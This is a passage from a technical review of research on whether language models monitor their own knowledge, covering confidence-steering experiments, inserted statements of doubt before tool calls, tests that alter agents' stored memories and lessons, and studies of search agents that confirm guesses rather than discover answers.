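The steering greatly changed how often Gemma answered, but did much less to limit its answers to questions it could get right. Between the strongest low-confidence and high-confidence steering, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that about half of the additional answers were right. When Gemma had to answer every question in the first phase, it was right 55.1% of the time, so the questions it declined under low-confidence steering were only slightly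 harder for it than average.

### Whether steering pushes the choice directly

The main objection to this experiment is that the vector may represent a preference for answering over abstaining, rather than confidence that the answer is right, because of how the researchers chose the 50 questions for it. They ranked questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in the option to abstain. If the vector does represent that preference, the experiment is circular, because adding the vector would push the model directly towards the choice that the researchers were measuring.

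In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to use steering to control how often models abstain. They compared cases in which a model correctly chose "Unanswerable" with cases in which it chose the right answer, and looked for features that distinguished the two. They strengthened the features linked to abstaining and weakened those linked to answering. An engineer may want this kind of control, but a vector that makes a model abstain more often doesn't necessarily work by changing its confidence.

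Kumaran and colleagues' vector is less direct than this. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so they did not compare answers with abstentions. The two sets of questions differed more in confidence in the answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27), but they differed in both. The activations also came from the last token before the model made its choice, where it may already be preparing to output a particular option.

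The paper's reply is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Kumaran and colleagues considered two such steps. Steering might shift confidence from the option to abstain towards the answers, or it might change the model's policy, meaning how likely it is to abstain at a given level of confidence. They measured the shift in confidence like this:

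shift = change in confidence in the best answer − change in confidence in abstaining

This shift accounted for 67.1% of the total effect, and the change in policy accounted for 26.2%. When the researchers controlled for question difficulty, the shift's share rose to 71.0%. A vector that made Gemma more willing to answer at every level of confidence should have acted mainly through policy, so the result counts against that version of the objection.

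On the scale of the analysis, the total effect was −0.82, and −0.32 remained after the researchers accounted for both steps. Subtracting the percentages from 100% leaves only 6.7% of the effect unexplained, but that understates the remainder because the parts don't add up to the total in a nonlinear model. The analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the shift in confidence and the decision to abstain, and that the confidence changes before the decision does.

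More seriously, pushing the model directly towards abstaining would also shift its confidence. The probabilities of the five options add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. Without steering, Gemma's average confidence was 37% in the best answer and 25% in abstaining. Suppose an experimenter used a logit bias, a fixed addition to the score of one option, to double the probability of abstaining to 50%. The four answers would then share 50% instead of 75%, and the best one would fall to about 25%. The mediation analysis would record a large shift in confidence, even though the model's relative preferences among the four answers had not changed.

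The shift is also bound to predict abstention well. Gemma outputs the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than its top answer. The shift measures the change in the difference between those two probabilities. It accounts for most of the effect, but that doesn't show whether the vector changed the model's confidence or directly changed its choice.

A comparison with a logit bias would help test whether the vector lowers the model's confidence in its answer. Hasanov and colleagues included a logit bias among the simpler methods they compared with their own. A logit bias towards abstaining leaves the probabilities of the four answers in the same proportions, whereas lower confidence should make them more equal.

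### A vector from before the option existed

In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran avoided the problem with the margin. He derived the vectors from activations recorded just after the model answered a question, before any prompt mentioned abstaining. One vector compared answers with high and low stated confidence, and the other did the same for confidence measured by the answers' probabilities. Kumaran removed the part the two vectors shared from each, then applied them to Gemma 4 31B as it decided whether to give a user its answer or abstain.

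Both vectors changed how often Gemma abstained. For the vector based on stated confidence, steering towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. These vectors can't encode a preference for a particular answer option, because that option didn't exist when Kumaran recorded the activations.

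It is less clear that they represent an estimate of whether the answer is correct. Across eight models, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later abstain than of whether its answer was correct, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. The difference was larger in the activations just after Gemma's answer, where a probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer.

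That conclusion brings back a weaker form of the objection. Steering along the vector for stated confidence may change how readily the model commits to an answer, which is close to the decision itself, rather than its assessment of whether the answer is right. The vector based on probabilities is better evidence of monitoring. In models that didn't reason before answering, probability-based confidence predicted correctness about as well as it predicted abstention, and steering along the separate part of its vector still changed Gemma's decisions.

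Readiness to commit was still related to correctness. In every combination of model and question set under the standard prompt, models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 2.8 to 25.9 percentage points. The models therefore had some ability to withhold their errors, but in many cases not much.

### Telling a model where to draw the line

In the fourth phase of the earlier experiment, Kumaran and colleagues tried to change the model's policy without changing its confidence. They told it to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be correct, and to answer only if the estimate was above a stated threshold. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. If the estimate was below the threshold, the model was to choose option 5, which now meant requesting advice from an all-knowing model.

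All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. A model could do that without using its confidence, by treating a high threshold as an instruction to be cautious. More importantly, at a given threshold, the models abstained more on questions for which they had shown low confidence in the first phase. For GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold affected abstention about equally.

The models did not follow the rule precisely. If a model's confidence rises by one percentage point, it should answer at a threshold one point higher. For GPT-4o, a one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.80-point rise in the threshold, while for Gemma it offset only 0.66 points. GPT-4o was also too cautious overall. According to the fitted model, GPT-4o would abstain half the time at a threshold of 46% even when its confidence was 80%.

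With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. So Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. The result shows that Gemma can combine a threshold with its confidence when the wording is right, but not that it would do so with an ordinary prompt.

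These results look more favourable than those of *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, in which models hardly responded to penalties for wrong answers. One reason may be that those models had to work out a threshold from the penalty, whereas Kumaran and colleagues gave their models the threshold directly. Moon also gave models the threshold and found almost no response, but most of Moon's models were much smaller, and Gemma's first prompt shows how much the wording can matter.

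### One sentence of confidence or doubt

*Nudgeability* describes an experiment that changed a model's written reasoning. The model first reasoned about a question with a tool available. The researchers cut its output at the end of the reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called the tool. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical in the two versions, so any consistent difference in what followed came from that sentence.

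In one example, the model was asked whether Gandhi watched the television show *Bonanza*. It worked out that Gandhi died in 1948 and that the show began in 1959, and concluded that the answer was no. After the sentence of doubt, it searched the web for both dates.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, and two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, through online services. The StrategyQA question set came with a web search tool. The MuSiQue set came with the relevant passages in the prompt and a tool that could pick out the most useful one. The researchers recorded each tool call but did not run it.

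They measured two things. Sensitivity is how much the sentence changes the model's behaviour overall:

sensitivity = share of tool calls after doubt − share of tool calls after confidence

Targeting lift measures whether the behaviour changes on the right questions. The researchers compared each decision with the model's decision without an inserted sentence. A change was well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had missed without tools, or switched to answering without the tool on a question it had got right. The lift is the share of changes that were well targeted, minus the share expected if the same number of changes had fallen on questions at random.

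Suppose a model answers 100 questions without its tool and gets 60 right. After a sentence expressing doubt, it calls the tool on 20 of them, and after a sentence expressing confidence, it calls the tool on none, so its sensitivity is 20 percentage points. If the 20 questions were selected at random, it would have missed 8 of them (40%) without the tool.

| Questions on which doubt leads to a tool call | Sensitivity | Well-targeted changes | Targeting lift |
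|---|---|---|---|
| 8 it missed and 12 it got right | 20 points | 40% | 0 points |
| 14 it missed and 6 it got right | 20 points | 70% | +30 points |
| All 40 it missed and all 60 it got right | 100 points | 40% | 0 points |

The last row shows that a model that always obeys the sentence has no lift, because it cannot choose between questions. Very high sensitivity therefore limits the possible lift.

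### Strong effects on the wrong questions

Doubt led to more tool calls than confidence did in every experiment. Across the 18 combinations of open-weight model and question set, the median sensitivity was 20.6 percentage points. For the two larger models, it ranged from 53 to 70 points. But the median share of well-targeted changes in the open-weight models was only 42%, and the median lift over random selection was 2 points.

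The medians hide large differences between models and tasks, as these examples show.

| Model | Questions | Sensitivity | Well-targeted changes | Targeting lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue | 14.0 points | 58.2% | +18.8 points |
| Gemma4-31B | StrategyQA | 17.3 points | 44.1% | +11.1 points |
| Gemma4-E4B | MuSiQue | 66.5 points | 29.1% | −0.4 points |
| Gemma4-E2B | MuSiQue | 24.2 points | 36.9% | −7.9 points |
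| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | StrategyQA | 70.0 points | 47.7% | −1.1 points |

Qwen3-4B was clearly selective on MuSiQue, while Gemma4-E2B changed its decisions on the wrong questions more often than expected by chance. On StrategyQA, the lift was positive for all nine open-weight models but small for most of them. Across both question sets, the lift was significantly above zero in 5 of the 18 experiments and significantly below zero in one.

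Several controls support the conclusion that the sentence's meaning matters. Cutting off the reasoning and letting the model continue without an inserted sentence changed the rate of tool calls by a median of only 0.3 points. Doubt also led to more tool calls than confidence when the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the sentence. The effect was usually smaller when they attributed the confidence or doubt to an expert instead of the model.

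A neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at", usually made little difference, but it reduced Qwen3-32B's tool calls on StrategyQA by 31.4 points, more than the confident sentence did. The model may have treated it as a sign that the question was settled. Because the neutral sentence was a less reliable control, the researchers compared doubt with confidence instead.

The lift is a rough measure of self-knowledge because the researchers used a single attempt without tools to decide which questions a model could answer. A lucky guess therefore counted as knowledge. No tool actually ran, so the study can't show whether the extra calls would have improved the final answers.

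### What an inserted sentence can test

In this experiment, the researchers inserted the same sentence expressing doubt on every question, whether or not the model's answer was wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether expressed doubt changes the model's behaviour, not whether the model would express doubt at the right time. To test that, researchers would have to let the model express doubt on its own and check whether it did so more often when it was wrong.

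High sensitivity does not show that the sentence changed an internal estimate of confidence, because the model may just be continuing the text, as it might after "let me check". Measuring the probabilities of its answers before and after the sentence would help show whether its confidence changed.

The low lift is informative even though the sentence contains nothing about the particular question. Suppose a model calls a tool whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, and the sentence lowers its confidence equally on every question. The model would then start calling the tool on questions it had been only just confident enough to answer without it. If the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its errors, those questions should include more than their share of errors, and the lift should be positive.

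So a lift near zero suggests that the model isn't combining the sentence with a good estimate of its own. It may follow the sentence regardless of what it knows, or its estimate may be poor. Some evidence suggests that models had useful information that they didn't use in response to the sentence. Without any inserted sentence, they called tools slightly more often on questions they would miss, and this difference grew from a median of 5.4 percentage points to 10.2 when the tool was the free, always correct expert.

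### How the two studies fit together

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment seems to show that models use their confidence to decide what to do, and *Nudgeability* that they respond to confidence without knowing when they need help. These findings are compatible, because the experiments differed. Kumaran and colleagues changed internal activations, while *Nudgeability* changed written text. In the steering experiment the model could abstain, which ended the attempt, while in *Nudgeability* it could call a tool and continue. The steering experiment also used a different model, Gemma 3 27B, which chose an option immediately, whereas the models in *Nudgeability* reasoned first.

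The two studies' results are also more alike than their titles suggest. In both, the intervention had a large effect on how often the model answered, but much less on whether it chose the right questions to answer. Steering made Gemma answer more questions, and about half of the extra answers were correct, close to its usual accuracy.

*Nudgeability* proposes replacing the fixed sentence with one that depends on an estimate of the model's uncertainty, for example from a probe or from how much its repeated answers differ. The model would read a sentence of doubt only when the estimate was high. If this made its tool calls much better targeted, the main problem would have been that the model wasn't producing or expressing a useful uncertainty signal on its own. If it didn't, even though the estimate predicted the model's errors well, the problem would be how the model uses the signal.

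## Experiments that alter stored memory

Suppose a user tells the Suez model that the canal opened in 1869. A week later, in a new session with no second model to consult, it gives that date immediately. The system may have saved the correction, the developer may have retrained the model in the meantime, or the model may just have got the date right this time. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing what the system has stored.

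### Telling a stored record from other sources

An experimenter can change the date in the record to 1872 (as in the earlier example), delete the record, or start a new session without the helper. The table shows the date to expect from a model that would otherwise answer "1859".

| Where the correct date is | New session | New session, record deleted | New session, record changed to "1872" |
|---|---|---|---|
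| Only in the text of the first session | 1859 | – | – |
| External memory | 1869 | 1859 | 1872 |
| The weights, after retraining | 1869 | 1869 | 1869 or 1872 |

The last cell is uncertain because a retrained model might have learned the right date and still follow a note with the wrong one. Even a model that follows the altered record may not have needed a record for the original correction. Deleting the record would better test whether it did. The experimenter should also repeat each test, since the original weights may sometimes produce 1869 by themselves.

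Deletion experiments can't always distinguish external memory from the weights, though, because facts stored in the weights can sometimes be deleted too. *Engram Injection* (2026) describes a system that keeps facts in removable units within the model's weights. On one set of questions, removing the units for some of the facts cut the model's recall of them from 0.98 to 0.01, while its recall of the others stayed at 0.97. Experimenters therefore need to know where a system stores its records, as well as whether those records can be deleted.

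### How current assistants save and retrieve memories

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, starts every session with a fresh context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of record that carry over. Users write instruction files, and Claude writes itself notes about things like a user's corrections or the cause of a bug. Claude doesn't save notes in every session, only when it judges that the information would be useful in a future conversation.

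The notes are plain text files, kept in a separate folder for each project. At the start of a session, software loads the first 200 lines of an index file, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less. Claude opens the more detailed files through tool calls when it needs them. A correction in the loaded part of the index therefore reaches Claude without a tool call, while a correction in a detailed file reaches Claude only if it opens that file. Users can edit or delete any of these files, so they can run all three tests by hand.

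The tests are harder to run on ChatGPT, which can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. To remove a fact, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it and any other source that contains it. An option called "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place, so a fact may still be stored even if ChatGPT no longer mentions it. A background process can also change records without anyone editing them. In OpenAI's example, it revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

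A simpler control is a temporary chat with personalisation turned off, which doesn't use existing memories or create new ones. This control doesn't rule out retraining, because a separate setting determines whether OpenAI may use a person's chats to improve its models.

### Reflexion and written lessons

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, an early design for learning from stored text. After a failed attempt at a task, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently. Software adds this account to the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights stay the same, so any improvement has to come from the new text or from having another attempt.

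In the Suez case, the lesson might be "Check whether a date refers to the start of construction or the opening." If the model then answers "1869", the lesson may have helped, but a second attempt or being told that its first answer was wrong may have been enough. Later experiments carry lessons over to new tasks, which removes the advantage of repeating the same task, but they still do not establish whether the model uses the content of the lessons.

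### Emptying, shuffling and corrupting memories

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four agent designs by altering their memories. They distinguish raw experience, a step-by-step record of an earlier task, from condensed experience, a summary or lesson drawn from such records.

| Design | When it collects experience | What it gives the agent |
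|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Before the test | Records of similar successes, and lessons |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | Similar earlier questions with their answers, and a short list of strategies and code |
| ReasoningBank | During the test | Lessons only |
| G-Memory | During the test, for teams of agents | Records and lessons |

The study used 13 models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it did not use every model with every design. The nine environments included factual questions, maths problems, simulated household chores, and tasks on websites.

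Zhao and colleagues altered the stored text given to the agent but kept the headings around it. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted parts of them, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols. In one example, the original lesson was to look up a person's exact name when search results conflict, and the irrelevant replacement was "Literature contains various genres and styles."

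Altering the raw records often had a large effect, while altering the lessons usually had little. The results below are for G-Memory with Qwen3-235B on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks.

| Change to memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Records the agents had collected themselves, emptied | 71.6% |
| Reference records collected beforehand, replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
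| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |

The agents succeeded 41 fewer times when given irrelevant reference records, but only one fewer time when given symbols. Some of the larger drop may have occurred because the wrong records misled the agents, rather than because they lacked the right ones. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own records lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, so the agents depended on the order of the steps as well as the words.

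Larger models did not make better use of lessons. Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters all responded much more to changes in the records than to changes in the lessons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on a set of multi-step factual questions with ExpeL's normal memory, and between 47% and 56% when the researchers altered the lessons. With only 100 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the test can't rule out a small effect.

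### A benefit from memory without use of its content

Agents might ignore lessons because the raw records are more useful. ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so experiments on it can test this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons from Gemini 2.5 Flash's prompt, its success rate fell on all four groups of web tasks. But when they kept the lessons section and filled it with corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless text, the model often did about as well as with the original lessons, and sometimes slightly better.

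Comparing an agent with memory to one without can't show whether a gain comes from the memory's content, because the comparison changes the content and everything around it at the same time. Suppose an agent completes 50% of its tasks with its lessons and 44% with no lessons section. If it also completes 50% when the section contains only symbols, the whole six-point gain comes from something other than the lessons' content. Reading in the heading that it has experience of a similar task might make the agent work more carefully. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence of a block of text, or its style, could produce the gain.

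The corrupted lessons provide weaker evidence than the irrelevant text or symbols. In the paper's example, markers replace a few words, so an agent could still read and follow most of the advice and behave much as before.

Success rates can also hide changes in behaviour. If a lesson helps with ten tasks and causes failures on ten others, removing it leaves the average unchanged, even though the agent used it on all 20. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which lessons caused trouble. In one, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent cited and followed a stored lesson against opening an order's details if the total was visible. It reported the visible total and failed the task. Without the lessons, it opened the details and succeeded.

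Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons why lessons often have little effect. Many lessons are too vague or don't fit the new task. Models also seem to give them little weight. An analysis of the Qwen3 models estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. The lessons scored consistently low, while the record of the current task dominated the later layers. Finally, some tasks hardly need memory. On two sets of 100 multi-step questions, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62% and 48%. Changing either the records or the lessons produced scores of 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second.

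Training can make an agent depend more on what it stores. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to save information in files during long tasks. The first time an agent's context was replaced, the researchers continued the same task with its files intact, blank, or swapped with files from another task in the same environment. Blank files lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and swapped files lowered it by 11.5. However, these files held notes on the task in progress, which an agent that has lost its context needs more than general advice from earlier tasks.

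### How an error can outlast its record

A wrong lesson can do harm even after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call error reproduction. Suppose the Suez model stores the lesson "For canals, give the year construction began." It later answers a question about the Panama Canal with 1904 instead of 1914, nobody marks the answer wrong, and the system saves a record of the task. Even if someone then deletes the lesson, the records it influenced remain. When the model next looks through them for patterns, it finds two canal answers that give the year construction began, and writes the same lesson again.

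Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence that avoids storing such lessons. It keeps records of earlier tasks and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent may write guidance based on relevant records, but the software discards the guidance afterwards. An error can still spread through the records, but the agent can't retrieve the faulty lesson itself.

They compared this design with others over ten rounds, each with 50 training tasks. After every round, they froze the memory and tested the agents on tasks they hadn't trained on. The table shows success rates after the last round. The averages cover three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science (ScienceWorld).

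| Design | What it keeps between tasks | Average | Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing | 40.6% | 29.3% | 9.4% |
| Trajectory memory | Records | 53.5% | 41.6% | 20.0% |
| Abstraction memory | Lessons | 49.0% | 42.7% | 18.9% |
| Joint memory | Records and lessons | 49.3% | 33.3% | 7.2% |
| ExpeL | Records of successes, and lessons | 45.0% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
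| Anti-Persistence | Records and outcomes | 59.9% | 54.7% | 30.6% |

With Llama 4 Scout, ExpeL did far worse than no memory on ALFWorld, and both ExpeL and joint memory did worse than no memory on ScienceWorld. But the paper's title doesn't describe the usual result, since lessons alone beat no memory in all nine combinations of model and task set. Lessons alone did worse than records alone in seven of the nine, and adding lessons to records also lowered success in seven.

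Anti-Persistence also has a method for choosing what kind of guidance to write, so discarding lessons doesn't explain all of its lead over the other designs. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version that wrote the same kinds of guidance but stored it for later tasks. For Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, storing the guidance lowered success from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the score with no memory. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it lowered success by 3.3 percentage points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

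These comparisons show that keeping lessons can be harmful, but not that error reproduction caused the harm. To look for error reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it. They then checked whether new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from records influenced by flagged lessons. They were in most of the six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may have retrieved some lessons mainly on difficult tasks, which would make harmless lessons look bad. Wang and colleagues also do not give the number of lessons in each group, and they describe the result only as an association. A stronger test would be to plant a lesson known to be wrong, delete it after some tasks, and check whether it reappeared more often than it appeared in a run where it was never planted.

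One experiment tested the immediate effect of a lesson's content. GPT-5.5 first wrote pairs of lessons on the same procedures, one correct and one wrong. Qwen3-Coder-Next then tried 30 app-based tasks. It succeeded on 40% with the correct lessons, 23% with no lessons and 20% with the wrong ones. So a model can use a lesson's content, at least when the lesson gives a specific procedure. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that many lessons have little effect because they are vague.

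### Separating memory from retries

When an agent both stores lessons and retries its failures, its final score combines the two effects. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (Wu and You, 2026) reported them separately. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs to draw 668 items, progressing from simple character components to complex characters. A human judge graded each image without knowing which version of the agent had produced it.

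One version had no memory. In the others, a second copy of Claude read the grades after each batch, usually of 50 items, and only then updated the memory. The memory held free-form notes in one version, and notes plus a bank of reusable drawing functions in another.

| Memory | Success on first attempts | Failures retried | Retries that succeeded | Success including retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
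| None | 32.8% | – | – | 32.8% |
| Notes | 37.4% | 45 of 418 | 12 | 39.2% |
| Notes and code | 35.6% | 56 of 430 | 6 | 36.5% |

Notes raised success on first attempts by 4.6 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, but the 2.8-point gain from notes and code was not significant. If Wu and You had compared only final scores, notes would have appeared to add 6.4 points, because the version without memory never retried anything.

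The gains were small for the amount stored. By the end, the notes ran to 5,111 lines and the code bank held 251 functions. The code bank did better on the last 300 items, with a success rate of 22.0% compared with 16.7% for notes and 15.0% for no memory. Those items were also harder, so the design can't show whether the advantage came from more stored code or from the kind of item.

Wu and You didn't test scrambled notes, so the gain from notes could come partly from something other than their content, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Use of the code bank is easier to observe, because a program has to import a stored function before calling it. In the version with notes and code, 46.1% of the programs that Wu and You checked imported a stored function.

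Because of a setup error, one version of the agent had been receiving the number of strokes in each character and the coordinates of each stroke's ends. Wu and You therefore added a version that had both the code bank and this information. On the last 250 items, it succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the code bank alone. The gain came from new information about each character, which is what a helper provides, and not from anything the agent had remembered.

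### False memories

A memory can accurately record one situation and still cause errors in another. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, call this false memory, although in psychology the term usually means remembering something that didn't happen. They count a memory as false when what the agent learned from its stored examples works well on those examples but much worse on a new task.

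They describe three causes. An agent may have learned a spurious correlation by relying on a feature that happened to accompany the right answers. Its environment may have changed, as when a self-driving car trained in the United States operates in Britain. Or its memory may conflict with new knowledge, such as a change in the law.

Their method, FAME, looks for false memory in the model's activations before it answers. The researchers put stored examples in the prompt and add a question from a changed situation. They then measure how far the activations have moved from their usual position:

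drift = average of [*h*(*M*₋ᵢ + *q*′) − *h*(*M*₋ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)]

Here *h* is the list of activations just before the answer, *M*₋ᵢ is the set of stored examples with one left out, *q*ᵢ is the question from the omitted example, and *q*′ is the new question. The average is over all the examples. A large drift suggests false memory if the change in the question shouldn't matter, and too little drift suggests it if the model ought to adapt. For example, an agent whose memories come from academic conversations may treat "X" as a mathematical symbol, but should change its interpretation when the subject is social media.

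FAME identified false memories with an AUROC of 76.2% to 96.7% across the three types. On more realistic tests of maths, programming and reasoning, it beat the best alternative by 3.4 to 23.3 percentage points. Tran and colleagues also found that a model's answers often did not reveal the problem.

This is weaker evidence that an agent can recognise a false memory itself. Like a probe, FAME is a program outside the model, and the experimenter has to decide whether the model should adapt. In one version, it measures drift along the direction that separates two possible answers. The researchers derive that this drift equals the change in the model's preference between the answers. The method may therefore detect which answer the model is about to give, even if nothing inside the model marks the memory as unsuitable.

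### Choosing what to store and what to trust

When an agent saves only useful lessons, the selection often happens outside the model, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model knows what it needs to learn. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Anchor that tests each lesson before storing it. After a task, the model picks out important decisions, rates whether each one helped, and writes a lesson about it. Software then replays each decision with and without the lesson and compares the probabilities of the available actions. It measures the change using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap.

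Most of the 2,785 lessons tested on ALFWorld barely changed the probabilities of the agent's actions, even at the decisions the lessons came from. Some lessons made a bad action more likely or a good one less likely. The test considered only the type of action, so it would have missed a lesson that changed which object the agent picked up. Anchor stores a lesson from a good decision if it shifts the probabilities by at least 0.05 bits and makes that decision more likely. For a bad decision, the minimum shift is 0.12 bits, and the lesson must make the decision less likely or make another action the most likely one. With Qwen3.5-27B, Anchor succeeded on 96.3% of held-out ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best alternative, and stored 41% fewer lessons than a version with no filter.

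*COUNTERMEM* (2026) also leaves the choice to other components. An evaluator tests a correction before the system stores it, and a separately trained selector later chooses one record or none. Such a system can monitor and control its memory even if the language model does neither. In Anchor, the model rates its own decisions, which is closer to monitoring, but it does so after seeing how the task turned out.

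Even when the model itself saves a note, it may just be following instructions. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction for its memory tool that Claude should record its progress because its context might be reset at any moment. A user's correction is also an obvious cue to save something. To test whether a model monitors its own knowledge, an experimenter could show it 100 facts without first asking about them, and let it save 20. The experimenter would then ask about all 100 in new sessions without the notes. If the model had saved mostly facts it would otherwise get wrong, and had chosen them more accurately than a program that saw only the wording, that would be evidence of monitoring. Two copies of the model taught different facts should also save different notes from the same list.

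Researchers also need to count both the wrong facts a system stores and the correct facts it fails to store. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses sets in which half the facts are wrong. It measures the share of stored facts that are wrong and the share of correct facts that the system stores. The second measure is necessary because a system that stores nothing would store no wrong facts.

Having another model filter an agent's lessons can help, even if the agent has no self-knowledge. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review lessons before an agent stored them, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent store, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson that seems sound to a reviewer may still not suit a particular task.

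A model also has to decide how far to trust a stored record. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses 300 test cases in which a stored claim conflicts with evidence in the prompt, and compares the model's results with and without memory. A model can pass by preferring the evidence in the prompt, so the cases don't test whether it knows how reliable its own knowledge is.

Testing whether a model monitors its own knowledge requires records that conflict with what it already believes. An experimenter could measure how often the model gets each of a set of dates right unaided, then give it a mixture of true and false records about them. A model that monitors its knowledge should follow a record more often when its own answer is unreliable, and lowering its confidence through activation steering should make it follow records more often. The mixture needs false records because, if all the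 records were true, a model that accepts every record would correct all its mistakes. It also needs true records because a model that is confident the Suez Canal opened in 1859 may reject a correct record that gives 1869.

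## Studies of how search agents seek knowledge

A search agent is a language model in a harness that lets it run many searches and read pages before it answers. In most experiments described so far, the model made one choice, such as whether to answer or ask for help. A search agent also has to decide what to look for, how to react to what it finds and when it has enough information to answer. Its logs are therefore the best place to study how models direct their own search for knowledge.

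### What knowledge seeking requires

A model that makes a tool call is seeking knowledge only if it identifies a specific gap in its knowledge, writes a query aimed at that gap, updates its view based on the result, and stops once the gap is filled. The two invented logs below show a model answering the question "When did the Suez Canal open?"

| | Log that fills a gap | Log that confirms a guess |
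|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Digging began in 1859, but the opening date is missing | The canal probably opened in 1869 |
| Query | Suez Canal date opened to ships | Suez Canal opened 1869 |
| Result | A history page gives November 1869 | The same page |
| Next step | The model answers "1869" | The model answers "1869" |

Checking a guess is often sensible, but only the first log seems to show a model finding a date it didn't have. The difference matters most when the guess is wrong. A search for "Suez Canal opened 1859" would return many pages that mention both the canal and 1859, and a careless reader could take them as confirmation.

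Even the first log isn't conclusive, because a model can write that a date is missing when it would have produced the date from its weights. Researchers therefore also need to test what the model can answer without tools. Missing information and the choice of harness both influence whether an agent looks for more information, asks the user or goes ahead with its own interpretation. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from 48 agent tasks, varies both by withholding information from the tasks and running each model in different harnesses.

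### Answering search questions without searching

Researchers often measure search agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions that normally take a person many web searches to answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models with no tools and four attempts at each question still solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks. The average over 24 combinations of model and benchmark was 38.9%.

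This average somewhat overstates the problem, because a question counted as solved if any of the four attempts was right, and because one of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, is meant to test what a model knows. But the result also holds for BrowseComp, where MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without searching.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from a fixed library, then let the agents search it. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions with no tools, but only 6.2% when they could search this library. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and do badly when confirmation isn't available.

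The drop has other possible explanations. The library still contained documents chosen to look relevant, which could have misled the agents. An agent that searches thoroughly and finds no support for a guess also has some reason to abandon it. The experiment shows that the agents often failed to give answers they could have produced from memory, but it does not show that they had been searching only for confirmation.

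To separate discovery from verification more directly, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. They called a query model-originated if that information came from the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it came from a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the four models with reported figures used it within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

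The low use of evidence is a clear failure to update. The origin of a query is a less reliable sign, because a model may have to propose candidates before it can rule any out. A model that doesn't know which state a question describes might search for each plausible state in turn. Those queries would all originate with the model, but it would still be discovering the answer.

### Questions about recent facts

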